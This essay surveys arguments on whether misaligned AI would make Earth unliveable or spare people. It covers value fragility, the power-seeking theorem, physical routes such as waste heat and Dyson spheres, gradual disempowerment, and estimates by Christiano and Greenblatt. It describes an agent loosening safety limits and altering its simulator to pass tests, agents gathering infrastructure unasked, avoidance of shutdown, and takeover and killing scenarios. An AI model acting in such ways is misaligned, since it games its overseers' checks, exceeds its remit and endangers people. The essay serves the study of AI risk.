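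The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extended version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues think more realistic generalisation would not remove the difficulty. This seems the weakest part of their case, because the same few concerns, such as health and freedom, affect our judgements of a vast number of outcomes. A model that had learned those concerns would not need separate instructions for each outcome.

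Their example of an energy grid is more persuasive. Developers reward a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Developers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but a more capable agent could find others, and a serious enough failure might leave the developers no chance to try again.

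### Limits on goals and on optimisation

An AI whose goals can be fully satisfied may leave plenty for everyone else. Suppose the AI in the three-goods example needed only 12 units each of a and b to satisfy its goals. It would have no reason to take the remaining 6 units, and human value would be 6.76, close to the maximum. But a target of 14.9 units each would leave only 0.2 units. An AI that could never be completely certain it had reached its target might also keep using resources to make sure.

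Developers could instead limit how hard the AI optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information about what people want can produce better results than a useless but harmless policy, as long as the AI does not optimise it too hard. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its pretrained version or stop reinforcement learning early. The law shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it, and a tighter limit can also make the AI less useful.

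People could also change the proxy as they see its effects, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. At (14, 14, 2), if people told the AI to balance a and c while leaving b alone, it would move the world to (8, 14, 8), and human value would rise from 5.97 to 6.80. If they then told it to balance a and b, it would move the world to (11, 11, 8), where human value is 6.88. Further corrections would bring the world ever closer to the even split.

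This works only if the AI can leave the third good untouched, does not waste resources, and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. It must also let people change its goal, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility. If the AI could waste resources freely, the only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off at once.

A further possibility is that the AI has the right values among others. Although Carlsmith generally accepts that value is fragile under extreme optimisation, he makes an exception for goals that give non-trivial weight to something exactly right. Suppose the AI maximises ln a + ln b + w ln c, where w is the weight it gives to the environment. It will then choose

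c = 30w / (2 + w)

If w is 0.5, c is 6 and human value is again 6.76. If w is 0.1, c is 1.43 and human value is 5.68. If w is 0.01, c is 0.15 and human value is 3.50. People who needed one unit of c would survive in the first two cases but not in the third.

A fairly small weight can therefore protect people, but only because this AI's score has diminishing returns. With a score of a + b + 0.1c, a weight of 0.1 protected nothing. So whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them depends on how that concern competes with its other goals.

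### Would humans be dangerous to one another?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith examines a more general argument for fragility, called "extremal Goodhart". It is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one in familiar situations, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the two may no longer be related. If they aren't, the state that scores highest on the wrong goal will probably be no better, by the right one, than a state picked at random.

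This argument isn't specific to machines, and people's values differ too, so Carlsmith asks whether it would make most humans "paperclippers" relative to each other. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky presents as a disaster. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. The two groups agree on many practical questions, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it.

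Humans have similar bodies and brains, so perhaps most of us would come to agree if we reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another suggestion is that people's selfish desires would eventually be satisfied, leaving the rest of their resources for more generous aims. He points out that if this would make humans safe, developers might be able to give AI systems desires that can be satisfied too.

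If even tiny differences in values were fatal, you could not trust anyone but yourself with the future. You could not trust yourself for long either, because falling in love or reading a book might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not attribute this view to Yudkowsky, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions are questionable and lead towards it. He expects a great many humans would do much better than a paperclip maximiser, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live.

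The three-goods example suggests why he may be right about many people. Someone who weighted a at 1.2 and b and c at 0.9 each would choose (12, 9, 9). For a person who cared equally about all three, this would be worth 6.88, compared with the best possible 6.91. Differences in emphasis do little harm when everyone values the same things and each of those things has diminishing returns.

Selfishness is more dangerous because it leaves other people out. Suppose a, b and c are now the resources of three different people. If the first cared only about herself and had unlimited power, she would take all 30 units and leave the other two with nothing. People this selfish have usually needed other people's cooperation, or at least had to fear their resistance, but a superintelligence might not. Carlsmith notes that being safe to "optimize all the future galaxies" without accepting any correction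 is a very high standard, and that no particular human seems to meet it. An AI with values no stranger than ours could therefore fail to meet that standard.

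## Why would an AI indifferent to people make the Earth unliveable?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine might turn the whole planet, along with everyone on it, into computers, because more computers would improve its chances of finding a proof. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips or count grains of sand could have a similar reason to do this.

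In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves, guard their goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted this. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain goals are useful as means to many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

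With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, spare copies of itself and defences. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build computers that plan how best to run the planet. Avoiding interference would also help an AI achieve its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

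According to Bostrom, an agent may have no good reason to gather resources if it lacks the technology to get them easily or to use them, or if rivals already hold them. His thesis that agents would tend to seek resources therefore applies most clearly to a superintelligence without serious competitors.

Weaker systems may show similar behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet infrastructure. They often reasoned that it would be generally useful, without a specific plan for using it to cheat. Nobody had asked them to do this, although it served only the task they were working on.

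### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of the thesis a mathematical form. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

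Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts optimally, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The first factor stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

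Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Having options gives an agent more power in this sense, whatever its goal.

The main results compare options by the futures they lead to. Suppose going right leads to the same pattern of possible futures as going left, plus some extra ones. Then for any set of rewards that makes left better, we can swap the rewards between matching states to get a set that makes right better. So among all the ways of shuffling the rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

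In a simple world, an agent can stay permanently in any of four places: a shutdown state, one spot in a room on the left, or either of two spots in a room on the right. If it wants the highest average reward over the long run, it will go to the best of the four and stay there. When we shuffle four different rewards among these places, shutdown gets the highest one a quarter of the time, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three-quarters of cases. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved that this share is at least three-quarters in a slightly richer version of this world, whereas the original theorem had guaranteed only half. They suggest that in Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available, perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

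The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, that the number of states is finite and that the agent can see which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems rarely meet these conditions, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The theorem also gives every shuffling of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. Finally, the theorem is about keeping options open, which need not hurt anybody. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources in ways that leave less for others.

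### From useful to catastrophic

A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses this example to distinguish what would be useful to have from what makes sense to pursue. If an AI's only aim were to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay it.

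Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that she would be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

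A bias is also much weaker than a prediction. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

The philosopher David Thorstad adds, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that agents usually have several goals. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

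Thorstad also shows how much the power-seeking theorem depends on the way we count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going in. A sophisticated agent might notice that the states in Dreamland are similar and ignore how many there are. In that case, the number of states is also a poor guide to whether the agent would accept being shut down.

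Thorstad's other objection resembles Belrose and Pope's objection to counting possible goals. He argues that most ways of shuffling his own values would have him rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but that this doesn't make him likely to do any of these.

These are good objections to the claim that an AI with random goals would probably destroy us, but they are less effective against the claim that an AI with an open-ended goal probably would. In Gallow's model, we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes any other, and the theorem's shuffling likewise removes any pattern in what an AI values. Real goals usually have patterns. An AI that wanted as many paperclips or digits of pi as possible could nearly always get more of them with more energy and matter. The argument for extinction therefore requires the AI to have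 at least one such goal, strong enough that concern for people doesn't outweigh it.

An AI indifferent to people has none of the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. His objection gives us reason to doubt that an AI would be indifferent, but little reason to expect an indifferent AI to show restraint. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, raises another objection, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, an AI might let its goals drift, but it would still have a use for energy as long as it had an open-ended goal.

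### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, so an AI could warm the Earth dangerously without emitting any greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what would happen to a planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy. Let Q be the waste heat per square metre and F the sunlight that the planet absorbs per square metre. Their formula for the warming is then

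ΔT = T₀ × ((1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1)

T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat. The exponent is one quarter because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a modest rise in temperature is enough to radiate away a good deal of extra heat.

Balbi and Lingam put human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. This is an average of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, or roughly 122,000 TW in total. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

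| Energy use | Doublings from today | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 1,220 TW | about 6 | 1% | 0.7 K |
| 12,200 TW | about 9 | 10% | 7 K |
| 36,600 TW | about 11 | 30% | 20 K |

A rise of one kelvin (K) equals a rise of one degree Celsius. The table uses the Earth's average surface temperature of 288 K. Some estimates instead use 255 K, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space, which gives a rise of 0.6 K for the second row and 17 K for the last.

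The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps heat. When Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, the formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave between 0.44 and 0.54 K. At 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, waste heat would add 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 watts they give for the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Those gases have already warmed the planet by more than 1 K.

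Warming of 20 K would kill a great many people. Sweating stops cooling our bodies when the air is too hot and humid, and much of the populated world would regularly pass that limit. Harvests would also fail in many places. Some people might survive near the poles or in cooled shelters, so humanity would not necessarily go extinct. A further doubling or two of energy use would leave the survivors very few places to live.

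If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, it doubles every 70 years and reaches the last row of the table in about 750 years. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet with growth around this rate could become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. An automated economy that built its own factories and power stations might grow much faster. If its energy use doubled every year, it would reach the last row in about eleven years, although the oceans would delay some of the warming.

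Today's data centres use far less energy than this. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 0.047 TW. That is about 0.2 per cent of human energy use and less than one part in two million of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The energy use of data centres alone would have to double nearly 15 times to reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, and nearly 20 times to reach 30 per cent. It has grown since 2024, but even a tenfold increase would account for only about three of those doublings.

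Solar panels add less heat than nuclear power, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they need far more land. Panels that turn 20 per cent of the sunlight reaching them into electricity produce about 36 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 1,220 TW would then take 34 million square kilometres, nearly a quarter of all the land on Earth. An AI that relied on solar power would therefore run short of land, and leave people without enough farmland, before waste heat became the main problem.

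Waste heat therefore becomes deadly only if an AI builds enormous amounts of nuclear power or brings in energy from space. It might stop before that point, because its own machines need cooling too, or it might move its industry off the planet. The calculation sets a limit on how large an energy-intensive industry on Earth could grow before the heat alone began to kill people, but it does not predict that an AI would go that far.

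### Blocked sunlight

An AI that moved into space might still make the Earth unliveable. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares considers why an AI wouldn't mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. One of his answers is that the Sun is a far larger source of energy. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures its light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

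We can estimate the cooling with the same formula by making Q negative. Blocking 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would cool the surface by about 0.7 K, blocking 10 per cent would cool it by about 7.5 K, and blocking half would cool it by about 46 K. For comparison, the Earth was roughly 6 K colder at the coldest point of the last ice age than just before industrialisation. As before, feedbacks would make the change larger, because spreading ice reflects more sunlight.

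The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would have a strong motive to collect the rest. Soares also mentions ripping the Sun apart, but that would take as much energy as the Sun now puts out in tens of millions of years. Building collectors would be much easier, though it would still require machines that could mine another planet or its moons and build copies of themselves.

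The collectors could leave a gap that let sunlight through to the Earth. Whether an AI would leave one depends on how it weighs the tiny amount of energy lost, but an AI that gave human survival no weight would need some other reason to do it.

An AI might also block sunlight to keep its machines cool. Suppose the machines on Earth used 36,600 TW and threatened to overheat, so the AI put up a shade in space that blocked 30 per cent of the sunlight. This would keep the average temperature roughly as it is now, which would be enough for the machines, but crops would get 30 per cent less light.

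### Altered air

In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell imagined a future climate conference that asks an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The delegates know that a badly chosen objective can be dangerous, so they insist that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The AI designs a self-multiplying catalyst that works very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The delegates had not included the air in the objective, so the AI sacrificed it, as in the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

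The example is a good one, though losing a quarter of the oxygen probably wouldn't kill everyone. People at sea level would have about as much oxygen as people in Bogotá, at 2,600 metres, have today. Those who already live high in the mountains would be in serious danger. If half the oxygen disappeared, people at sea level would have slightly less than people now have in the world's highest permanent town, at about 5,100 metres in Peru, and many could not live like that for long.

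It would also be hard to use up so much oxygen. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes, and burning every living thing on Earth would consume only about 0.1 per cent of it. Russell doesn't explain where the oxygen goes in his story, but an AI would need some other material for it to react with, perhaps iron-bearing rock dug up and crushed on a vast scale.

Russell has also suggested that an AI might remove oxygen in a way we don't yet understand. In an interview with the news agency AFP, reported in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, he said that such fears do not concern current systems, but that better AI could take lethal action beyond our understanding. An AI might have a motive to remove oxygen, since oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires. But protecting machines with coatings or sealed buildings would usually be much easier than changing the whole atmosphere.

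Adding something harmful to the air takes far less effort than removing oxygen from it. Carbon dioxide has risen by only about 150 molecules per million molecules of air since industrialisation, and that rise is the main cause of present warming. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. An automated industry that ignored its emissions could overheat the planet at a much smaller size than one that warmed it through waste heat alone.

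Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes much of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us*, but he writes in the discussion below it that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. He considers the by-products of rapid industrialisation much more important than a Dyson sphere, and more plausible. The evidence so far supports him, because ordinary industry has already changed the climate noticeably, while nobody has built a collector for a Dyson sphere.

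### Land and living matter

Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else" is the best-known statement of the danger from indifference, but taken literally it is a weak reason for an AI to kill people, because atoms are far more plentiful elsewhere. The carbon dioxide in the air contains roughly ten thousand times as much carbon as all human bodies combined, and rocks contain far more metal.

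Soares makes a more substantial argument about the biosphere, meaning all living things. He recalls from an old calculation, which he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of it releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This seems about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in plants, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Humanity takes more than 30 years to use that much energy, but the Earth absorbs the same amount from the Sun in about two days.

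The biosphere would therefore be most attractive as fuel to an AI that had good robots but few power stations, and the AI could use it only once. Soares replies to the objection about scale that the AI can use both the biosphere and the Sun, as long as it gets more energy from living matter than it uses to collect it. His reply is sound for an AI with no competing concerns and plenty of spare machines. While machines are scarce, however, those sent to cut down forests can't build power stations, which might be a better use of them.

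An AI with little use for people's bodies could still endanger them by taking the land they depend on. Farms and pasture take up about a third of the world's land, and an AI might want the same flat, accessible, well-watered ground for mines, factories and solar panels. By taking enough of it, the AI could cause a famine without attacking anyone. Humans have driven many other species to extinction by clearing forests and draining wetlands, often without noticing that those species were there.

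Taking over land requires the least new technology, because people already have machines that can clear forests and pave fields. But the process could easily stop short of extinction. An AI that used half the world's farmland might kill billions of people but leave others with enough to eat. To kill everyone, it would have to keep expanding until no useful land remained, or combine the loss of land with damage to the climate.

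### What an AI would need first

All these routes require a huge physical industry that can run and repair itself. Warming the planet by 20 K through waste heat would take about 1,800 times as much power as humanity uses now. A Dyson sphere would need factories in space, and removing half the oxygen would need planet-scale chemistry or mining. A model in a data centre has no such industry and depends on people who mine ore, make chips and mend power lines. Even a completely indifferent AI would therefore have reason to keep those people alive until machines could replace them.

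The AI would also have to control that industry. If people still decided where to build power stations, they could refuse to build the ones that would make the Earth too hot to live on. People would notice the land disappearing or the temperature rising and would try to stop it, so the AI would have to overcome their resistance. The physical routes mostly describe what an AI might do after a takeover and don't explain how it could carry one out.

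Soares suggests that an AI might kill people during or soon after a takeover, before environmental damage could, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all and reliably stopping them. A critic in the same discussion answers that an AI with plentiful robots could easily guard every person. Russell told AFP that an AI that decided people were in its way could release new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war.

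Christiano thinks that after an AI takeover, conflict is more likely to cause human extinction than an indifferent AI's desire for resources. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them. Powerful AI systems might also fight one another. One that grew a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything, so it might seize people's resources even if it would rather leave them alone. Soares expects fewer drawn-out fights because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead more easily.

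### Damage without a decision

Competition could also make the Earth unliveable without a war or a sudden takeover. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, describe a "production web" of automated companies. At first, companies use AI tools to help their managers. The tools work well, so companies that rely on them more heavily outcompete the others. Soon these companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for people to follow. They gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, even though no person or machine ever decides that humanity should die.

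Pollution by ordinary companies has a similar structure, but automation removes a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies share a region. Each can save $5 million a year by dumping its waste, which does $20 million of damage spread equally across all ten. A company that dumps bears only $2 million of the damage it causes, so it gains $3 million. But if they all dump, each suffers $20 million of damage to save $5 million, so they would all benefit from an agreement to stop.

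Now suppose the damage falls only on people, because the companies' machines don't eat, drink or breathe. Dumping then doesn't harm the companies, so they have no reason to agree to limit it. Even perfect cooperation between AI systems would not protect people here. Someone who cared about people would have to set the rules and be able to enforce them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain how people might lose that ability. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people's labour, taxes, military service and consent. If AI systems took over most of this work, governments and companies would depend less on ordinary people and could more easily neglect them. These changes could reinforce one another. For example, companies enriched by automation could pay for lobbying that weakened the laws restraining them.

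The gradual route meets the same three requirements in a different way. People build the industry themselves because it is profitable. They hand over control one decision at a time, and each decision may look sensible. By the time they want to resist, they may rely on the same companies for food, electricity and medicine, so shutting them down would also kill people.

But this route gives people more time to act than a takeover would. Governments have stopped serious environmental damage before, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The officials who signed that agreement, and the owners of the factories that made the gases, needed protection from ultraviolet light like everyone else. An automated company could keep running with a damaged ozone layer, so people would need to write and enforce environmental limits while companies and governments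 still depended on people.

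## Would an AI spare people because it costs so little?

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could keep the Earth habitable by leaving one small gap. If the Earth has radius R and lies at distance d from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that reaches it is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Some people who favour rapid AI development find this comforting. They argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth's resources.

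Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), replied by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. He would hardly notice losing that much, but he won't send it to a stranger for that reason. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky says that almost everything depends on the "if he wanted to". An AI that did want people to live could spare them even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 100,000 of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

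Several readers thought Yudkowsky had picked a poor example. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is over a million times $77. But Arnault presumably chose causes he cared about, which supports Yudkowsky's point that giving depends on what the giver wants. Another reader objected that people would be asking the AI only to let them keep something they already have. Most humans see a large moral difference between declining to give a stranger $77 and robbing him of it. An AI that cared only about how much energy it ended up with would see no difference, so this objection holds only if the AI has some respect for what belongs to others.

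Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight, and he expects developers to keep going until they build one. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI might also build a more ambitious one to do its work.

### Could people buy their sunlight?

Trade might protect people even if the AI didn't care about them. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot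 dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the workers alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the land that feeds one person yields $5,000 a year through that person's labour, but would yield $50,000 a year under solar panels. An AI that could take the land would do better to take it. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories when cars made their labour worth less than their hay.

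A critic commenting on his essay answers that taking things by force also has drawbacks. People fight back, and other AI systems learn that this one robs its partners. This is a good reason to expect trade while people can still resist, or while other powerful systems would punish theft. It gives little reason to expect trade if an AI could overpower people easily and without consequences.

An AI that expected to meet aliens one day might also keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, in case the aliens would trade something for them. Some writers also hope for "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can work out how the other reasons. Soares finds trade with aliens plausible, but he has found a related argument about distant civilisations to be "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. All these bargains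 need someone out there who wants humans in particular and wouldn't be just as pleased with some other happy species, and nobody has any evidence about whether anyone like that exists.

### How little would an AI have to care?

In the 2023 discussion below *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by letting people die. He thought sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to build its industry a little more slowly to keep the Earth liveable. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

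A delay would leave the AI with fewer resources, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Suppose, as a round number, that everything the AI could ever reach would be lost at a steady rate over ten billion years. A month's delay would then lose it one part in 120 billion of the total, which falls within Christiano's range.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), similarly estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. So even an AI that wanted people to survive might not leave them the Earth.

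Christiano argues that even a tiny preference for sparing people would be enough, because doing so would take such a small share of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals they barely care about, such as protecting wild places they will never visit or showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with room for some small concern for the civilisation that created it. He could accept an estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

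Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, so they are weak evidence about AI. In an exchange with Soares about kindness, Christiano argued that one example is still better than none. He added that language models learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and that developers reward the models for kind behaviour. He sees no reason to think this training is less likely to produce kindness than natural selection was.

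*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human society favours kindness partly because people can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants to make a deal. Developers are probably worse at detecting real concern in an AI, because they mostly judge what it says and does, and a capable system could imitate concern. But the essay allows that real concern might be fairly easy to instil. An AI that had it might cooperate with us even if it didn't share our taste in art or humour.

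Our treatment of animals suggests a limit to Christiano's argument: a small concern for the weak protects them only if no stronger goal conflicts with it. Humans probably spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them.

### Caring about something rather like humans

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if the concern has to last while the AI becomes far more capable and reflects on what it wants. The developers would still have to aim even a weak concern at the right thing.

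He told Christiano that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an improved substitute for us, which he counts as killing us. In the longer exchange, he said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. He wouldn't if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, even though the fish might not have chosen that.

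Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help others in this way. He said that if the creatures could talk and hated the plan, most people would try another. He thinks an AI wouldn't need exactly the right form of concern to avoid murdering the people it wanted to help.

This argument is convincing about murder, because the AI would know that nearly everyone would object, but less convincing about gradual change. Soares worries that people might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep the people who already exist and warp them, rather than kill them. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival.

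### A small share of a vast fortune

One part in 120 billion could still be an enormous amount. Suppose the AI can reach four billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. It would then lose about three billion stars by delaying a month. If it valued each star as much as the last, it would spare people only if it valued their survival more than everything it could make from those three billion stars.

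A reader of Redwood Research's post imagined an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. With the numbers above, this means it would wait less than two hours to spare them.

A critic in the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the same point with an example about fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples, unless he also likes variety. The critic concludes that slight concern for people has no effect by default, and would matter only if the AI's goals had some extra feature.

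Greenblatt replied that he uses "small motivation" to mean a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are. He finds this natural, because even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI would not spare us if it cared only about the final arrangement of matter. The critic thinks the kind of concern Greenblatt describes fits humans well but is a poor guide to systems trained by reinforcement learning.

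The fact that sparing people would take few resources doesn't settle whether an AI would do it. An AI would spare them if it weighed the loss as a share of everything it could have, or if it had a rule against killing people who already exist, but it might not if it added up value across the universe. Current models learn from human text, which is full of rules against killing, and this supports Greenblatt's view. But no experiment has tested how a model would trade human lives against galaxies that it could actually have.

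### When the price goes up

The estimates so far assume a patient AI with no rivals and nothing to fear from people. An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it waited, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1 per cent of the total value, about a billion times the earlier figure. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to take over, because what it stood to gain would have lost much of its value by the time it won. It might prefer to accept a deal from humans now.

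Competition between AI systems can add just as much to what an AI would lose by sparing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems control equally large industries that double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice as large, and the paused system's share of the total falls from a half to a third. If the larger side would win a war between them, the system that paused could lose everything, which is why Christiano fears conflict more than indifference. The two systems could agree to pause together, but each would have to trust the other or be able to check that it had paused. If they couldn't, the systems that used no resources to protect people would tend to outgrow the rest.

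People also pose the greatest threat to an AI when it is weakest. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. But an AI in the middle of a takeover would not yet have those resources, and it would have to decide whether to kill people long before it controlled any galaxies.

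An AI might also care slightly about people but never act to save them. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals that need few resources and are unrelated to their main business. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt combined these considerations into an estimate in September 2025. The estimate assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power and does not address how likely that is. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them drastically without their consent, and humanity as extinct if a takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

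He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it.
2. He puts the chance that a small motive fails to protect people at 20 per cent, for reasons such as impatience or a race between AIs.
3. He sees a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This lowers the chance of failure to 15 per cent.
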